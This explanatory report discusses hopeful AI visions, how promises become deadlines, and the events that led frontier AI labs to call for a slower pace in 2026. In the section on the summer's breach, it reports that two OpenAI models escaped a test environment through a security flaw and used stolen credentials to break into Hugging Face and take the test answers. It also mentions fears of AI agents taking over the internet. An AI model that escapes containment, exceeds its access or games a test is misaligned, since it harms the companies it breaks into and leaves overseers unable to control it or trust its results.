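To believe this story, however, a reader has to accept a lot about politics. The forecasters assumed that the American government would make only wise decisions, and they concentrated on making China's agreement and the inspections believable. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology would take a year or two to get ready. A sceptic may reject the treaty but still expect the $1.6 million, much as Drexler's readers continued to believe in abundance after they gave up on the assemblers.

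### Who can change course

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three texts, each chosen to represent a rival camp. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, represents people who fear extinction. Andreessen's manifesto represents accelerationists, and a statement by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics of AI's present harms. DAIR's members want the communities that technology affects to help design it.

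| Camp | Future | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI disempowers or kills everyone unless governments intervene | Build an international "off switch" during a short remaining window |
| Accelerationist | Markets and technology bring ever greater abundance | Build, and keep governments out of the way |
| Present harms | Technology serves marginalised communities, or else deepens existing injustice | Organise, share power and refuse harmful systems |

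Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each of the three camps treats the future as largely fixed unless people adopt its remedy. They call the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's account fatalistic for this reason, which stretches the word. A surgeon who tells a patient he will die without an operation isn't a fatalist, because she thinks the operation could save him. Fatalistic acceleration requires the stronger belief that restraint would change nothing, which none of the three camps quite holds.

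The visions differ in whom they expect to act. Andreessen's manifesto treats an engineer at an AI company as a hero, while the extinction camp's account says governments have to stop her. DAIR offers her the clearest role in slowing down, since it treats refusing to build something as a legitimate choice, but its good future contains no superintelligence for her to look forward to. Like the extinction camp's account, *AI 2040* leaves most of the important decisions to governments. An engineer could find it convincing and still see no reason to change what she does at work, unless she decided to campaign for the treaty.

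### How a promise becomes a deadline

A vision can also speed up a field without persuading the people who work in it. In 2009, the sociologists Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared picture of the society that a technology will help create. Jasanoff later defined these imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" (quoted in Oldenburg and Papyshev). By this definition, one essay is not an imaginary, but it can become part of one when ministries, companies and universities start to plan around it.

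Jasanoff and Kim compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials mostly saw themselves as containing a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials saw it as a way to develop the nation. South Korea kept building reactors after American utilities had almost stopped ordering them. It also had little coal or oil of its own, so its officials' view of nuclear power was probably only part of the reason.

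Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of technology, described in the 1990s how a promise turns into a requirement. Researchers promise a result to win attention and money. Funders who accept the promise write it into their plans, and other organisations begin to rely on it. The researchers then have to deliver, and whatever they achieve becomes the basis for the next promise.

Computer chips are the best-known example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. From the 1990s, the industry published roadmaps of what each part of the manufacturing process had to achieve, and by when, for the doubling to continue. A firm that made lenses for chip factories could see years ahead what its customers would need, and knew its competitors were reading the same roadmap.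 Chip companies would have competed without the roadmaps, so it is hard to tell how much the prediction sped up progress.

A forecast about AI could set the pace of work even for people who haven't read it or don't agree with it. Altman's essay forecast robots that can do tasks in the real world, perhaps in 2027. An investor who believes him might pay for a data centre and expect a return. A manager might then turn that expectation into a spring target, which an engineer would have to meet even if they had never read the essay or thought it reckless. Altman describes a "flywheel" in which the money AI makes pays for more infrastructure. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a similar finding about governments by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who studied AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable, and Bareis and Katzenbach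 argue that such promises lock countries in because the resulting investments have to produce returns.

A trial that asked individual engineers for their opinions would miss this effect, because a vision could speed up their work without changing their views. It could also make them more cautious while their deadlines got shorter.

Promises don't always harden in this way. Altman writes that "intelligence too cheap to meter" is within reach, echoing a promise that Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made about electricity in 1954. Nuclear electricity never became that cheap, and utilities lost interest in new reactors as costs rose. A promise seems to put pressure on a field only while its funders think the promise can still be kept at a price they will accept.

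In principle, a promise of caution could become a requirement as well. If two governments had agreed on a limit for AI and planned around it, a company that wanted to exceed the limit would have to explain why. But the date in *AI 2040* could also become a deadline. Alexander thinks people should wait until 2100 if that is the advice of AI systems they have good reason to trust, but voters who had spent ten years expecting superintelligence in 2040 might not agree.

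### What readers have made of them

An author's recommendations are a poor guide to what readers will do. Altman has said that Yudkowsky's warnings helped interest him in AGI. Altman's own reassurance had the opposite effect on at least one worried reader, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but objected that he was trying to convince people everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be.

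People mostly judged the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* by opinions they already held. Semafor reports that accelerationists rejected the plan's premise that superintelligence is very dangerous. In the online discussion, one reader wanted to go much further than the plan and ban researchers from sharing discoveries. Kokotajlo answered that such restrictions might also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The reader admitted to having only skimmed the scenario, but later wrote that it had "given me things to think about". Another participant, who had worked on the project for months, said they had seen better plans but none as detailed.

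The detail can make these visions harder to read and less persuasive. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* was written because the original was so long that many people who ought to read it probably wouldn't. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a reader doubted that material so far from ordinary politics would persuade politicians. According to Alexander, the forecasters had already moved their ideas about dividing up galaxies out of the main text to avoid putting off officials in Washington. Two years earlier, Rudolf and Florence wrote that people in AI policy avoid talking about the more fantastic benefits of AI in order to look less weird.

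Some of these texts have reached powerful people. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published proposals for slowing American AI development, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. But *AI 2027* was mainly a warning, so its success is weak evidence about positive visions. It had made Kokotajlo well known before *AI 2040* appeared, so the subcommittee might have invited him even without *AI 2040*.

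### Contests, courses and scenario exercises

The organisations that promote positive visions have also asked people to create their own. The Future of Life Institute lists several such projects besides its 2022 worldbuilding contest. Screenwriters entered pilot scripts set in a good future in a Los Angeles competition. Participants in a two-day hackathon in San Francisco in February 2024 looked for institutions that could help people develop transformative AI safely. On a course that began there a year later, learners designed scenarios for 2035 and worked backwards from them, as people did in Boulding's workshops.

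These projects produced scripts, imagined worlds, a podcast series about futures set in 2045, and *Tomorrow's AI*, a website with 13 scenarios, some good and some bad. They probably gave participants practice in thinking about how a future might come about as well as what it might look like. In their accounts of the programmes, neither institute reports asking participants, before or after they took part, how fast AI should develop.

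*AI Pathways* came closest to testing its effect on readers. The Foresight Institute worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about milestones in both scenarios, and offered $5,000 for the best comments. The forecasts can show how likely people think the milestones are, which is a useful measure of credibility, but not whether reading the scenarios changed what anyone expected or how fast they wanted AI to develop.

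Of the 26 people the project credits with interviews or feedback, four had affiliations with Anthropic, Google or Google DeepMind. These four helped shape the scenarios, so they were probably interested in alternatives to a race before they read them.

The courses would be the easiest programme to evaluate. If more people applied than could attend, the organisers could choose among suitable applicants by lottery, then ask everyone the same questions about speed three months later. With 40 people on the course and 40 who were not selected, they would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.63, which is larger than most of the effects in the experiments on imagining the future. Pooling ten such courses would lower the detectable effect to about 0.2. The institute could also show each visitor to *Tomorrow's AI* a randomly chosen scenario first, then ask about their work and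 whether AI companies should speed up or slow down. About 3,100 visitors, split between a good scenario and a bad one, would be enough to detect a difference of 0.1, although few would be likely to build frontier AI.

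## What preceded the AI companies' calls to slow down in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that all four of the biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei and Altman had both published hopeful visions of AI well before then, so their change of position offers a rough test of whether such visions make builders more patient, though many other events that summer could also explain the change.

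### From the breach to the legislative outline

Anthropic and Google DeepMind were calling for ways to pause or slow AI development before the summer's most alarming incident. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its code. In mid-July, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American-led international body that could slow the whole industry if necessary, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language article *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026).

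On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed environment during a hacking test. The models found a previously unknown security flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face and take the answers to the test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its model training.

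A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It opens with the hope that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", then warns that AI may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but does not ask anybody to slow down immediately. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

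On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which made large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, and Amodei published his essay on September 12.

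In that essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators much the same access as its employees, so that they can check its promises and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

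He immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. Altman agreed that companies needed to slow down and promised evaluators similar access to OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right".

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law that would require companies to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also limit their speed to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier AI more generally, but Amodei still rejected a pause.

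### The reasons they gave

The essays and the signatories' comments give four main kinds of reason, which would enter the decision model in different ways:

| Reason | Example | Effect in the decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet | Raises the risk of going ahead now |
| Automated AI research is near | The July statement warned that AI could outrun people's ability to control it | Raises the same risk and leaves less time to reduce it |
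| New means of coordination | John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines hoped the statement would show companies that others saw the need too | Lowers the expected chance that a rival builds anyway |
| A better future worth protecting | Vie McCoy of OpenAI imagined "a thousand beautiful futures" | Raises the value of success, which can favour either haste or care |

The main things that preceded the AI companies' calls to slow down in 2026 were danger and the nearness of automated research. Amodei wrote that these two things had convinced him to call for a slower pace. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. He also thought that agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face breach, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage.

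Some employees described a similar change of mind. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years evaluating what AI can do and was still shocked by the recent pace. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but now rather wished it were harder. Mowshowitz collected Penington's comment and many others in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

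Amodei believed that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. But he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. In the decision model, this increases the safety gained by waiting. His argument also resembles Bostrom's case for a brief pause late in development.

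Coordination was still mostly a goal for the signatories, since the statement says that the necessary tools do not exist. Dean Ball of OpenAI argued that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. But the statement was itself a small act of coordination. An engineer in July 2026 could read the names of hundreds of colleagues and rivals who shared her worry, whereas Rotblat's friends at Los Alamos did not know why he had left. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he was glad to see the labs agree.

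The July statement treats a good future as a reason for care, since it says that people may need more time "to realize AI's potential". In Amodei's essays, a good future is mainly a reason to build AI. He opens the September essay with cures for most major diseases, and recalls that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later, which he says makes him feel the urgency personally. In November, he lists AI's great benefits among his reasons for opposing a pause. He would slow down because of the danger, but his hopes seem to limit how far.

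McCoy similarly supported the statement because recent events had shown that alignment needed more work than expected, and because coordination could make an enormous difference. McCoy then assured accelerationist followers that McCoy, too, wanted to eliminate death and disease, and promised to fight any attempt to pause forever. So a person can hold a hopeful picture of the future and still support restraint, but McCoy gives the danger as the reason for restraint.

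These comments are weak evidence of why people signed. Only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left one, and they were writing partly to persuade a government. The reasons also overlap. The researcher David Krueger told Nolan he guessed that many people just felt a general unease with several causes.

By one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, the signatories made up only 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google and DeepMind's. People who did not sign may have been opposed, undecided, busy or worried about their jobs. The signatories disagreed about how useful the tools would be. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a plan to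 a panicked reaction in a crisis.

### Why 2026 and not 2024

Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace" in 2024, almost two years before he called for a slower pace. His hopes changed little in between, and in his September essay he again predicted rapid cures, economic growth and a revival of democracy. Because his vision stayed much the same while his conclusion changed, the vision alone was not enough to make him ask for a slowdown.

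Amodei's hopes for the future may still have made him readier to accept a commercial loss in 2026, because he thought so much was at stake. In the decision model, a builder who expects a better future will give up more to protect it once waiting reduces the risk by enough. Nobody can tell from his essays whether a less hopeful chief executive, faced with the same danger, would have done the same.

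Warnings also don't explain why the calls came in 2026, since people had been warning about AI for a decade and Musk had backed a call for a pause in 2023. The new developments in the summer of 2026 were that AI had broken into another company's computers and that researchers could see it speeding up their own work. This fits the messaging test by Engagious, in which a real incident persuaded people more than warnings did.

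The breach cannot be the whole explanation either, because Anthropic's request for a pause mechanism and Hassabis's proposal both came before OpenAI disclosed it. It probably mattered most to Altman, whom Axios calls a leading proponent of acceleration. Hassabis and Musk changed their positions less in September. Amodei's concern about speed had been building for months. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the giant talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. By September he was asking for AI to slow down as well as for government to speed up.

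Public pressure had also grown. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, describes a sudden surge of public and congressional outrage after Coxon's resignation, but adds that Amodei's essay was not necessarily a response to it. Four days is a short time to write a three-step plan for the world, but the outrage could still have influenced the decision to publish it. If public pressure did contribute, that would fit the history of the Nuclear Freeze, when officials adjusted to a movement that alarmed them.

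Earlier in July, the AI Futures Project published its 2040 proposal, a vision that described in detail how rival countries might wait. But in the comments Mowshowitz collected, no signatory credits it, or any other published vision, with changing a view about speed. Promoting hopeful visions did not stop Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *Positive visions for AI*, from signing the July statement. But his signature does not show that the vision made him cautious, because he had already urged great caution about self-improving AI in that essay.

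Hope sometimes came after the call for restraint. McCoy said the letter was the first thing that had made coordination seem possible, and Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo became substantially more optimistic about people's choices when he saw it. The correlations Geiger and colleagues found between hope and action could also arise partly because action leads to hope.

The hopeful opening may also have made the statement easier to sign. Mowshowitz thinks a blunter text would have attracted fewer important names. Soares disliked how soft the opening was. He said a bridge's engineers would look bad if they began by praising the commute while experts disagreed about whether the bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing. Sending randomly chosen employees versions with and without the opening sentence could have shown how many signatures it added.

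### Self-interest and empty words

Several critics think the companies were mainly acting in their own interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Huxiu mentions people who suspected in July that leading companies had instead fallen behind and wanted to change the rules.

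A slowdown can help a leading company keep its lead or give a trailing one time to catch up, so critics can find a selfish motive either way. The charge is therefore hard to disprove, though it may still be true. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, he was not asking Anthropic to give up much. Karpf accepts that the concern may be genuine, and asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

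Other critics doubt that the calls to slow down mean anything. Two days before Amodei's essay, Shultz (2026) wrote in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down* that Coxon had spent only a few months at Anthropic and had offered little hard evidence of what he saw there. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said technology companies have long paid lobbyists to work against what the companies say in public. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. This criticism is more damaging than the suspicion about motives because it concerns something OpenAI did. Outside checks are also the first step in the plan that Altman later endorsed.

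The companies had a strong financial reason not to mean their calls to slow down. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's essay. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing. The fall in share prices suggests that some investors believed a slowdown was possible, and that even talking about one lowered AI companies' market value.

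### The case against slowing

The most common objection to slowing down was that China would pull ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". He was applying the fear of a worse rival to a whole country. On that view, the prospect of a wonderful future gives Americans no reason to wait, because they would lose that future if they did.

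Amodei shares much of this fear, and rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He proposes slowing the rival as well. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to countries such as China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. In the decision model, a builder with a larger lead loses less by waiting. But chip restrictions could also make China less willing to cooperate, and the third step of Amodei's plan requires its cooperation.

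Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, objected on the day the July statement came out. According to Huxiu, he wrote that predicting doom and centralising control of AI was the more dangerous course. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the statement, so two leaders of the same company who presumably know the same facts about its models can disagree about pace.

Others worried about the economy. Axios estimates that about 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown could hurt people who have never worked on AI, including anyone whose pension fund holds AI-linked stocks.

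Martin sees "a collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that someone will eventually invent whatever can be invented. He thinks this is why the companies talk about pacing AI rather than pausing it indefinitely, which would seem pointless to them. So the belief that AI is coming need not make people hurry. Anthropic had earlier doubted that one lab could achieve much by pausing alone. In its view, quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the world needs.

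### What the companies did next

Anthropic carried out the part of the plan it could do alone. Amodei wrote in November that it had begun working with embedded evaluators, and that the White House had advocated similar steps for the whole industry. The American government had also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These measures could make a slowdown easier to verify, but they do not themselves slow AI development.

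Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to slow down. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation had largely stalled and that Trump had dismissed calls for regulation, but that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's proposals for regulating AI met with little enthusiasm outside the company, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

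OpenAI's record is mixed. After the breach, it paused some training and said publicly that it had deactivated the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. In August, it said it would slow the development of Astra because of concerns about cybersecurity, but it released GPT-6 Astra less than a month later. Five days after that release, according to Axios, it revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

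Shutting down a model that has broken into another company's computers fits Amodei's plan, which is for companies to take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not to stop training them. But OpenAI said it had never intended to release that model to the public, so it probably lost no sales by shutting it down. It would be better evidence of restraint if OpenAI or Anthropic held back a model because outside evaluators wanted more time, even though the model had passed the company's own tests and a rival was releasing one.
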